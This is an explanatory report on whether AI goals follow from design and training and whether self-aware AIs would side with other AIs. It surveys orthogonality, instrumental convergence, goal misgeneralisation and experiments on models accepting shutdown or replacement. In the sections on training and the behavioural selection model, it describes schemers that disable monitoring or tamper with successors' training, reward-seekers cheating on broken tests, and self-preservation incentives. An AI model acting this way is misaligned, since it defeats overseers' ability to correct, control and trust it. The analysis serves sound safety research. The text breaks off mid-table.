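# Can an AI's goals be predicted from its origin, and would it value other AIs over people?

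## What is being asked, and what counts as an AI's own kind?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Most agents in use in 2026 combine a large language model, a program that learned to produce text by processing an enormous quantity of it, with software that lets the model browse the web, write code or operate a computer over many steps. Developers now give these agents long tasks with little supervision, so two old questions about thinking machines have become practical.

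This report addresses two questions. The first is whether anyone can predict an agent's goals from its origin, meaning its design, its training and the human writing it learned from. The second is whether an agent that knows it is an AI would prefer other AIs to people. Popular fiction mostly assumes it would. In the *Terminator* films, for example, the computer system Skynet makes war on humanity with an army of machines, and no one asks why the machines are all on its side. The two questions belong together because a preference for AIs would be a goal like any other, so it would also have an origin.

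### How developers make a present-day AI

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly each time the network's output misses its target. The finished model is essentially a very large file of weights, which a company can copy and run on any number of machines.

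The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers show the network billions or trillions of examples, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A language model's task at this stage is to predict what comes next in a document, which requires a good deal of insight into people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from a Claude model that their employer, Anthropic, had only pre-trained. The model completed a short story in which Linda asks an old colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. Writing that ending requires some working model of what Linda and David each believe and want. Marks and colleagues call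 such simulated characters personas.

Developers turn the predictor into a product through post-training. They fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or an automatic check scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of selection, because it strengthens whatever inner patterns produced the rewarded behaviour. Developers shape the model's goals only indirectly, through the examples and rewards they pick. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly refines one of the many personas the network can simulate. They call this persona the Assistant, and it is the character users talk to. They leave open whether the underlying network has any aims of its own.

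### What it means to say that an AI has goals

If they are right, it matters what the goals belong to. Marks and colleagues think it risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as a reader attributes ambition to David. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance allows such attributions more generally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as attributing beliefs and desires to a system wherever that predicts its behaviour well.

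Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, start from a formal definition on which a mouse in a maze has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is trying to get cheese" predicts its moves. If the maze has no cheese, every route is equally good, so seeking cheese and wandering look the same. If it does have cheese, the mouse might want that piece, any cheese at all, or just an end to its hunger, and its moves can't show which because all three goals predict the same ones. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a description fits a system and is not an objective property of the system.

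We can predict an AI's behavior without settling whether it really has goals, as long as it acts as if it does. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts that all his talk of AI goals and fears may be metaphor, because a capable agent will act as if it had them either way. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and argues that, on a wide range of philosophical accounts, systems built on language models can have real beliefs and desires.

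Goals can also be final or instrumental. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. Many people file a tax return to stay out of trouble, and as the philosopher Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will*, one would not normally say they have a drive to file it.

The distinction can be hard to see in behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through mazes drawn in text characters. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal square every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. Someone who had watched only the mazes with doors would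 have correctly called the key an instrumental goal, but would not have predicted that the model would also go after keys when there was no door.

Self-awareness here means an agent's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) grades this in five levels, from lowest to highest: identifying itself as an AI, telling a test from real use, understanding how its developers trained it, reasoning about what its outputs mean for its own future, and predicting its own behaviour. None of these abilities implies conscious experience. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish phenomenal consciousness, or what it feels like to be in some state, from a system's capacity to represent itself as one thing among others. They treat whether such self-representation feels like anything as a further question.

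Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge current models have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted, partly because a model that recognises a public benchmark may have memorised it.

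### Three grounds for predicting a machine's motives

Bostrom's paper is best known for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom argues that we can still predict something about what an intelligent machine will want, and he gives three grounds for doing so.

The simplest ground for prediction is design competence. If designers can engineer an agent to stably pursue a goal they choose, it will pursue that goal, and a more intelligent agent will do so more resourcefully. The second ground is inheritance, which applies when a machine is derived from a human template. Bostrom's example is a software emulation of a particular person's brain. It might keep that person's motives, though he warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The third ground is convergent instrumental reasons. Agents with very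 different final goals will want many of the same means, such as continuing to exist, gathering resources, and keeping their goals unchanged. This kind of prediction improves with the agent's intelligence, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

"Origin" covers design competence and inheritance, but not convergent reasons, which do not depend on an AI's history.

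A language model doesn't fit neatly into either of the grounds for predicting an AI's goals from its origin, which are design and inheritance. Its designers reward behaviour and hope that it acquires the goal they intend. Its human template is the writing of millions of people, including their fiction, arguments and lies, which is a much looser guide to its goals than one brain would be. Bostrom also lists in-group loyalty among the motives that a member of an intelligent social species might have evolved, and says that an artificial mind need not care about such things at all. So if an AI turns out to be loyal to other AIs, the loyalty either came from its origin or is useful to it.

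### Who belongs to an AI's own kind?

The AIs that an AI might be loyal to as its "own kind" could be defined narrowly or broadly. The narrowest definition includes only the running instance, the single process that handles one conversation. Broader definitions add its copies, meaning every instance that runs the same weights, then the successors that a developer builds from it or trains to replace it, then other models from the same developer, and finally all AIs.

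Even what counts as a single AI is unsettled. Chalmers asks what a user is talking to, and Chandaria and colleagues summarise his candidates as the model, a piece of hardware running it, the thread of memory within one conversation, and a "virtual instance" that can persist across conversations. He favours the virtual instance when one model produces all the replies, and the thread when several models take turns but the user seems to be talking to only one AI.

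We can't tell what an AI would do to "side with its own kind" until we specify which kind. Suppose a developer asks a model to help train a better one that will take over its work, after which the developer will delete the old weights. If the model's kind is only the running instance, the new model falls outside it, and the instance was going to end with the conversation anyway. If its kind is every copy with the same weights, the deletion eliminates that kind. If its kind is its lineage, the replacement arguably advances it. If its kind is all models from the same developer, little is lost unless the replacement comes from a rival company. If its kind is all AIs, the group gains a stronger member, so the model should want to help.

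A model might also care only about its goal and not about any of these groups. Bostrom points out that software that can copy itself and switch bodies has little reason to value any particular body, so what matters for survival may be that its goals continue. Such a model would willingly let a successor with the same goal replace it. Salib thinks it would often have reason to doubt that a successor shared its goal. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on. Giving the successor the same goal may not help if each AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, because the first AI has then built a stronger competitor. On this argument, AIs have the same reasons as people to fear more capable AIs.

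Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested versions of the replacement case on actual models. They took five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuned copies of each on 1,200 short dialogues stating what "I" refers to: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal the model pursues, or its preferences. They filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. They then gave the models dilemmas. In one, a maintainer proposes to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to either an identical copy elsewhere or an unrelated model. In another, the model has built a far more capable successor in its own series and chooses whether to train it as a continuation of itself, as an individual that puts its predecessor's orders first, or as one that follows the human operator.

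| What "I" refers to | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Trains the successor as its own continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Running instance | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Model family | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% | 43% |

The unmodified models showed little attachment to anything, and made the successor follow the operator 96% of the time. A few sentences of definition changed that in different directions. Models that identified with their weights readily accepted replacement if the same weights survived elsewhere, and mostly refused otherwise. Models that identified with the running instance refused either way. These results come from forced choices in imaginary situations, by models with no tools and nothing at stake, after a light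 fine-tuning that Hao and Ho ran only once per variant. They still suggest that an AI's sense of its own kind is not fixed by what the AI is made of, and that training can change it, perhaps by accident.

The experiment's results also make it hard to say whether a "family" model that protected a sibling would be acting out of loyalty or self-preservation. Only 39% of these models' answers called an identical deployment "me". The others typically described both deployments as members of one lineage and parts of a single self.

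An AI's own kind could also include more than machines. *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, a speculative forum essay, describes a hypothetical AI that identifies with everything that strives to survive, including humans. One commenter objected that where an AI draws the boundary of its self is separate from how it regards people, and saw no reason to expect any particular view of people. The objection seems right, and it counts equally against the assumption that an AI which thinks of itself as an AI must regard people as outsiders.

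### Care, cooperation and resemblance

An AI might give another AI's work a better mark than it deserves because it cares about AIs for their own sake. That would be a final goal. If it cares about the other AI only because they are both AIs, regardless of what the other AI does or is worth, this is in-group preference, which is what people usually have in mind when they imagine machines siding with machines.

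An AI might instead cooperate with other AIs because it expects something in return. Salib argues that AIs that feared more capable successors could cooperate to resist building them, and that machines may manage such collective bargains more easily than humans do. If a group of AIs refused to build their replacements, they would appear to be acting in solidarity, but each could be indifferent to the others and protecting only its own goal.

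Or the reviewing model may just be responding to the writing style. A model that learned to write in a certain style may rate that style highly whether a person or another model wrote the text, even without knowing who the author is. *Know Thyself* (2025) treats the ability to recognize one's own output as a separate capacity, self-recognition, and describes the existing evidence for it as mixed.

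Researchers can distinguish these motives by changing one thing at a time. Help that serves a goal should stop when the benefit does. A taste for familiar prose should weaken when someone paraphrases the text, but persist when the text is falsely labeled as human-written. Care for AIs should follow the label. But the label test only works if the model knows which group it belongs to, and *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) shows that researchers can't assume it does. In that study, experimenters told models that they were some other company's model and then tested their preferences again. When the experimenters asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of that period, which model it was, it typically answered that Google had trained it and gave no name.

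## Does intelligence or self-awareness settle what an AI wants?

If the orthogonality thesis is true, becoming more intelligent makes an agent better at getting what it wants, but its final goals can't be inferred from its intelligence. Some people instead expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself what is worth wanting. If they are right, an AI's origin matters less as it gets smarter, because all very intelligent agents will end up with similar values wherever they started.

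### From Hume to the orthogonality thesis

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Believing it is raining will lead you to take an umbrella only if you also want to stay dry. Someone who enjoys getting wet can hold the same belief on the same evidence and leave the umbrella at home. On this view, reasoning can correct a person's beliefs about the weather, but it can't make them want to stay dry.

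Bostrom similarly separates intelligence from goals in machines. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so getting better at searching doesn't by itself change an agent's goal. A chess engine built to lose as fast as possible would need to evaluate positions about as well as one built to win.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, do motivate people by themselves, Bostrom points out that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them. He also separates intelligence from rationality in the richer sense that some philosophers use. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains, except those that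 will come on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, because the man could still plan flawlessly, and the thesis is only about that kind of intelligence.

Armstrong admits in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less capable won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had to consult it. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

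His main argument starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to maximise any reward signal it is given, but needs more computing power than any real machine could have. Suppose something like AIXI had the goal of making paperclips and was used to design a machine that could exist in our world and would make as many paperclips as possible. If it could succeed, a capable paperclip-maker is possible, even though the designer itself could never be built.

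The thought experiment doesn't prove the claim, since the best possible design for some goal might still be a poor one. But Armstrong shows how much a person has to believe to reject the claim. They would have to believe that there is some goal that no system of rewards could train a capable agent to pursue, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce an agent to pursue. They would also have to believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build such an agent would fail. Even a society that wanted to achieve the goal itself would have to be unable to do so efficiently, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. For AIs of roughly human ability, he has a simpler argument. People have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and if even one person has had a goal, it should be possible to build an AI that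 has it, if only by copying that person's brain.

These arguments concern which agents are possible and don't show which ones people will build. For designers, Armstrong concludes only that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung adds evidence from current AI training. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at almost any reward they choose, including a badly chosen one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely, and very competently, because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether developers could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence with any reward. If not, those abilities would somewhat limit which goals could accompany them.

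### Would a more intelligent mind find out what is right?

Intelligent people are often good at moral reasoning, which can seem to conflict with the thesis. But even a strong correlation between intelligence and morality in humans would not transfer easily to AIs, because intelligent and unintelligent people share much biology and upbringing that a machine need not have. The evidence from humans is also mixed. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong's list of scientists, however, includes the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard, both Nazis, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who mailed bombs to people. Neither Aaronson nor Armstrong offers a proper sample.

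Müller and Cannon (2021) make a more careful objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think people who warn of a superintelligent AI with bizarre goals use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people predict that the AI will escape human control, they imagine a mind like ours but much better, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. When they claim that it could have any goal, they mean only skill at reaching a given goal. But a mind like ours can reflect on its goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

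Dung argues that an intelligent AI could change its goals but might not want to. An AI that wants only paperclips could write excellent papers on ethics and correctly report that making paperclips is not a worthy aim. But changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so by its own standards the change would be a mistake. People do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that their truly final goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. Dung also suggests that an AI's goals may come from a process that its reasoning doesn't affect.

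This reply works best for an agent with one clear goal. People have many conflicting goals, and when they reflect, they often use some goals to correct others. For example, a person might give up a cruel ambition because they also care about their friends. A language model that learned from the writing of millions of people may be more like a person than like the paperclip-maker, in which case reflection could change what it does. But the result would depend on the concerns it started with.

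The most ambitious objection comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are. Dung takes it from the mathematician Olle Häggström. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths, that they can be known, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is therefore motivated to do it. If so, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the first premise (moral realism) and about 41% towards the third (moral internalism), although Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

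Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Strict internalists can accept that a professor of ethics might give others good moral advice and feel no pull to follow it. They would say that the professor isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, because a sincere judgment would come with some motivation to act on it. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then killed everyone, so their view doesn't rule out such a superintelligence.

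Some critics doubt that abilities can vary independently of values in practice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely tied to learning to respond to its other features. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sense without damaging its general ability. These claims are about how minds develop, so they affect which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely, but they don't show that the others are impossible. They also make origin more important. If an organism's values come from what its ancestors needed, we have to ask what a machine learned from and what it needed to succeed in order to predict its values.

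### What self-awareness adds

Becoming self-aware gives an agent more beliefs. The agent may learn that it is a language model, that a company can retrain it or delete it, and that thousands of other AIs run on the same design. Hume argued that beliefs alone don't determine what an agent wants, and this applies to beliefs about oneself too.

Suppose a DNA test reveals that you have a cousin in Norway. Whether you book a flight or never think of it again depends on how much you already care about family. Similarly, an AI that learns that other AIs exist now knows which things resemble it, but its response depends on whether it already cares about such things.

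Hostility also needs a source beyond intelligence or self-awareness. To resent being owned, an agent has to want independence, status, or something else that ownership denies it. Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the covers of old science fiction magazines on which monstrous aliens carried off women in torn dresses. The artists found the women attractive and didn't consider why a giant insect would. Writers who assume that a machine will rebel as soon as it understands its position may be making the same mistake, by attributing to it the pride and wish for freedom that a human would already have.

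Self-awareness can still make an agent more dangerous, because it can lead the agent to act on a motive that had no effect before. An agent that wants to finish a long project has no reason to interfere with its off switch if it doesn't know that anyone can switch it off, but it may have one once it learns this. An agent that cares only about the present conversation can learn the same fact and do nothing about it.

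In Hao and Ho's experiment, defining "I" differently was enough to change the models' choices about being replaced. I think this probably happened because the models had already learned from human writing that people protect whatever they regard as themselves, so a new definition of "I" changed what they protected. The experiment doesn't settle whether knowledge alone produced the motive, because Hao and Ho didn't test models that had learned from text without any self-protective characters.

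### What we can forecast without knowing the goal

Even if neither intelligence nor self-awareness reveals an agent's final goal, some of its instrumental goals may be predictable. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. These AIs would try to understand and improve themselves. They would make their goals precise as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and protect this function from modification. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

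Bostrom's list, which overlaps with Omohundro's, consists of survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He explains how even a modest goal could lead an AI to seek a lot of resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could build them, recount them to be sure, and then build better instruments for counting. Each check makes success slightly more certain, so if the AI wants nothing else and loses nothing by checking, it has no reason to stop.

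Bostrom also gives exceptions to his list. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever. An agent whose partners can inspect its goals might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, so that they will trust it. And an agent that arrives late among powerful competitors may find nothing left to acquire.

A simple calculation shows why we would expect such tendencies even without knowing an agent's goal. Suppose an agent must choose between a ferry to one island and a train that stops in three cities, and it can get off the train at any of them. We don't know its preferences, so we treat the value it places on each of the four places as a separate random draw from the same distribution. Each place is then equally likely to be its favourite. Three of the four are on the train line, so the agent takes the train with probability 3/4. With *n* cities on the line, the probability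 is *n*/(*n* + 1).

The train is attractive only because it keeps more possibilities open, which is the basic reason for expecting agents with very different goals to want money or freedom of action. But if the three cities are so alike that the agent would value them identically, they count as one place and the probability falls to 1/2. The probability also falls if taking the train means giving up something the agent cares about, though we can't calculate by how much without knowing more about its tastes. Even in the simple version, the agent has a 1/4 chance of ending up in each of the four places, so we can predict that it will probably take the train but not where it will go.

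### Gallow's test of the lists

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applies the same approach to the lists themselves. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns every complete way the world could go a random number for how much Sia would like it. Every world has the same expected value, high and low values are equally likely, and learning how much Sia likes one world gives no information about the others. He then asks which choices Sia is more likely to make.

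In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the options are. If Sia can seize a power station or leave it alone, and has no later choices to consider, half of all possible sets of desires favour each option. This holds even if seizing the power station would be useful for many purposes, because Sia may also care about how it gets what it wants and may dislike seizing things.

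When there are three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over many possible worlds, so it usually falls near the middle, whereas a certain outcome can be extremely good or bad. The best option is therefore more often a fairly certain one. In one of Gallow's examples, three options differ only in how much they leave to chance, and Sia's probabilities of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%, from most to least certain. The result requires the random values to follow a bell curve.

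Gallow finds that, in decisions with several stages, Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later, for the same reason that the agent in the example takes the train. He also finds that it is biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three possible histories. If the values it assigns to the three are drawn at random from the same distribution, it will keep its desires with probability 2/3.

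Gallow does not find a bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. An option that leaves an AI more choices can also put its survival at risk. In one of his examples, an AI called Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, so Sia will probably play. Improving its own mind may leave more to chance, because Sia can't know what it will choose afterwards.

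He also warns that an agent won't necessarily try to get everything that would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few people try to become billionaires, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. An agent can also be biased toward an act and still be unlikely to do it. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

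*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends more of the lists. It defines an agent's power by the range of results the agent can bring about, including results that are only probable. A living agent can usually get the same result as if it were dead by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. So survival gives an agent at least as many possibilities as death, and a random agent will favour it. The same goes for free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney thinks the case for general resources such as money or energy is similar, but needs stronger simplifying assumptions.

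Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival mainly because they count outcomes differently. Tarsney's model can treat a world where the agent is dead and a world where it is alive and doing nothing as the same outcome. Gallow counts them as different worlds, so Sia may love one and hate the other. Tarsney's model seems better suited to an agent that has been told to fetch coffee and cares about nothing else, and Gallow's to an agent with strange tastes about everything, including its own actions.

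Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can predict every choice of an agent with unknown goals. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can veto one and face equal chances of the other three, or boost one to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest will use the veto, because boosting leaves a 1/6 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome will use the boost, which gives that outcome a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Both options give the agent some control over the future, so we can't predict which one an unknown agent will prefer without knowing what sort of goals such agents tend to have.

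He makes an exception for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because almost any goal would make that power attractive. If many powerful agents keep one another in check, as people and states do now, he thinks the general argument may be of little use for predicting what any one AI will do.

| Proposed common means | On whose list | Gallow's test | Tarsney's analysis |
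|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Both | No general bias | Largely supported |
| Keeping final goals | Both | Bias in many decisions | Assumes goals stay fixed |
| Self-improvement or better thinking | Both | No general bias | Supported where it yields free information |
| More resources | Both | No general bias | Some support |
| Loyalty to other machines | Neither | Not tested | Not tested |

*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids Gallow's objections in another way. It argues that a human power to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, and derives this from premises about the agent's persistence, without assuming that goals are random. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do, because a small reason to avoid being overridden might never outweigh the agent's other reasons.

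### Sharadin's challenge

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin accepts the orthogonality thesis for the sake of argument but disputes the argument Bostrom builds on it. Bostrom needs to show that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. On the natural definition, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires something to compare the action with. Comparing it with doing nothing doesn't work, because sometimes doing nothing is the best way to succeed. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative.

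He illustrates this with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he eats people rather than poison, so he has a reason to choose people over poison. His neighbours needn't worry, though, because he will almost never face that choice. Similarly, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to seek extreme resources rather than none. To be dangerous, it would need a reason to seek extreme resources rather than moderate ones, and many goals don't give it one. Someone who wants a stick of gum needs about a dollar, and a million dollars won't make the purchase any more certain.

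Defenders of Bostrom can reply that some goals have no natural end point. An AI that calculates digits of pi, for example, can always use another computer. Sharadin allows that such goals may be more dangerous, but says nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He adds that seeking extreme resources is harder and riskier than seeking moderate ones. His argument therefore works well against the claim that AIs will seek power almost regardless of their goals, but it is less reassuring about an AI whose developers tell it to increase a company's profits without limit.

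None of these writers' arguments depends on loyalty among machines, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom lists it. Armstrong comes closest when he says that almost any agent would benefit from being able to cooperate with others of similar ability. These partners could be humans, companies or machines, and he notes that an AI would drop the cooperation once it stopped serving its purpose. This gives an AI a reason to form alliances, but no reason to care about other AIs simply because they are AIs.

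### Foreseeing the end without the moves

Even a correct list of instrumental goals would not let us predict exactly what a very intelligent agent will do. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge held that nobody can foresee in detail the actions of a mind much smarter than their own. If you could predict every move a stronger chess player would make, you could play just as well yourself. Yudkowsky added that you can still be confident about how the game will end. A beginner playing a grandmaster should expect to lose, even though they may not guess a single move correctly.

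Bostrom makes the same point about convergent means. We might be able to predict that a superintelligence would protect itself, but not how, and it might even use physical phenomena that humans haven't discovered. We therefore can't rely on listing the ways it might avoid shutdown and blocking each one.

The beginner's forecast depends on knowing that the grandmaster wants to win. If the grandmaster has secretly decided to lose to cheer the beginner up, the forecast is wrong, and the grandmaster's skill makes the defeat more convincing. By contrast, we can make a fair guess about the first move of the agent choosing between the ferry and the train, but almost none about where it will end up, because we know nothing about its tastes.

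## Can an AI's goals be read off its training?

Developers choose an AI's training tasks and reward the behaviour they want, so its goals aren't drawn at random as they were in the calculation about the ferry and the train. But even someone who knew everything about a model's training might not be able to work out what it cares about, because reward depends on what the model does, and very different motives can lead to the same action.

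Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with the example of a barn in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might end up caring about red barns, or it might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Any of these would lead it to paint the barn red, so the difference appears only when something changes. If the owner now wants the barn grey, an AI that likes approval will paint it grey, but one that likes bright colours has a reason not to.

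*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny network to find cheese in virtual mazes and always put the cheese near the top right corner. When they later put the cheese somewhere else, the network went past it to the corner. It had learned roughly to go to the top right and, once there, to get the cheese. In the training mazes, this rule earned the same score as "get the cheese".

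*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives this kind of failure its name. A model misgeneralises its goal if, in a new situation, it still has the abilities needed to do what the developers intended, but its behaviour fits a different goal that was also consistent with its training. A network that just got lost in new mazes wouldn't count, because its abilities would have failed. The definition doesn't require the network to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

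### The behavioural selection model

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, developed the behavioural selection model as a way to reason about which motives an AI is likely to have after training. The model describes an AI in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the network that influence what the AI does, such as a desire to please the user or a habit of running the tests before handing in a program. The model is used to work out which patterns would make the AI act, during training, in ways that cause the training program to strengthen those same patterns.

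To answer this, Redwood's researchers draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it brings about. For a coding agent, the main path looks something like this:

agent edits the code → tests pass → grader gives a high reward → training strengthens the pattern behind the edits → the pattern influences the deployed agent → the agent gains long-term power

An agent can earn reward in more than one way. The tests might pass because the program works, or because the agent wrote the expected answers into it. Flattering the user might also raise the reward. An AI could care about any step on the way to the reward, which matters for predicting its goals.

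An AI might be a reward-seeker, which wants the reward itself or wants its present patterns to survive into deployment. A schemer cares about something beyond reward and deployment, such as a long-term goal that its developers would reject. It wants high scores only because they will get it deployed, where it can acquire the power to pursue that goal. A third kind of AI has no overall aim. It has a collection of habits and tastes that tended to earn reward, and so were reinforced, such as liking to see tests pass or complimenting users.

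If all three were as good as possible at earning reward, they would behave identically in training, writing good code when that earned reward and cheating when cheating did. In deployment they could behave very differently. The schemer would have a reason to disable the software that monitors it, or to tamper with the training of later models. The reward-seeker would have a reason to find new ways of getting a high score, and a more capable one would find more of them. The patchwork would probably carry on with its habits, sometimes where they make no sense, like the maze-running model that kept fetching keys after Arghal and colleagues removed the doors. So developers who catch an agent cheating on its tests learn that cheating earned reward, but not which of the three agents they have.

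### Three motives and a few broken tests

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how much we can learn from the scores. Suppose a company is training a coding agent, and we start by giving a 90% probability to a patchwork of honest coding habits, 9% to a desire for reward and 1% to a hidden long-term goal. In each round of training, we multiply each probability by the average score that an agent with that motive would get, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%. After *n* rounds, the odds of one motive against another are the starting odds multiplied by (first score ÷ second score)ⁿ.

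If every task has sound tests, all three motives lead the agent to write working code, and all three score 1. After a thousand rounds the agent may be an excellent programmer, but our probabilities for its motives are still 90%, 9% and 1%, as they were before training.

Now suppose 5% of the tasks have broken tests, which reject correct programs and accept only programs with the expected answers written in. The agent with honest habits fails these tasks, so it averages 0.95. The other two cheat and still average 1.

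| Motive | At the start | After 45 rounds | After 90 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coding habits | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| Desire for reward | 9% | 47% | 83% |
| Hidden long-term goal | 1% | 5% | 9% |

The hidden goal has become about nine times as likely, although nobody rewarded hidden goals, because a schemer cheats wherever a reward-seeker would. For the same reason, the odds between the two stay at 9 to 1 however long training continues. If the company repaired the tests after round 45, the scores would be equal again, but the odds would stay the same.

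The result depends on which candidates we list. An agent that habitually writes in the expected answers whenever a test looks broken would also score 1, and it needn't care about reward or have any hidden goal. A careful schemer might refuse to cheat for fear of being noticed, and it would then score the same as the honest agent. Training also adjusts one network little by little rather than choosing among finished minds, and that network might contain something of all three.

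### The AI 2027 forecast

Because the starting odds matter so much, it is useful to see how people who have thought about them set them. Kokotajlo's forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, and concerns an imaginary system called Agent-3. The company that owns Agent-3 runs 200,000 copies of it to automate AI research, and devotes about 95% of its research effort and experimental computing to making its AIs more capable. Other AIs grade Agent-3 against a written specification of how it should behave, but only on a small portion of its training tasks.

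Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated the probability that various goals would feature prominently in what Agent-3 ends up doing. The estimates add up to more than 100% because several goals could be prominent at once.

| Source of the goal | What would favour it | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Graders apply it accurately and reward rarely conflicts with it | 25% | 5% | 40% |
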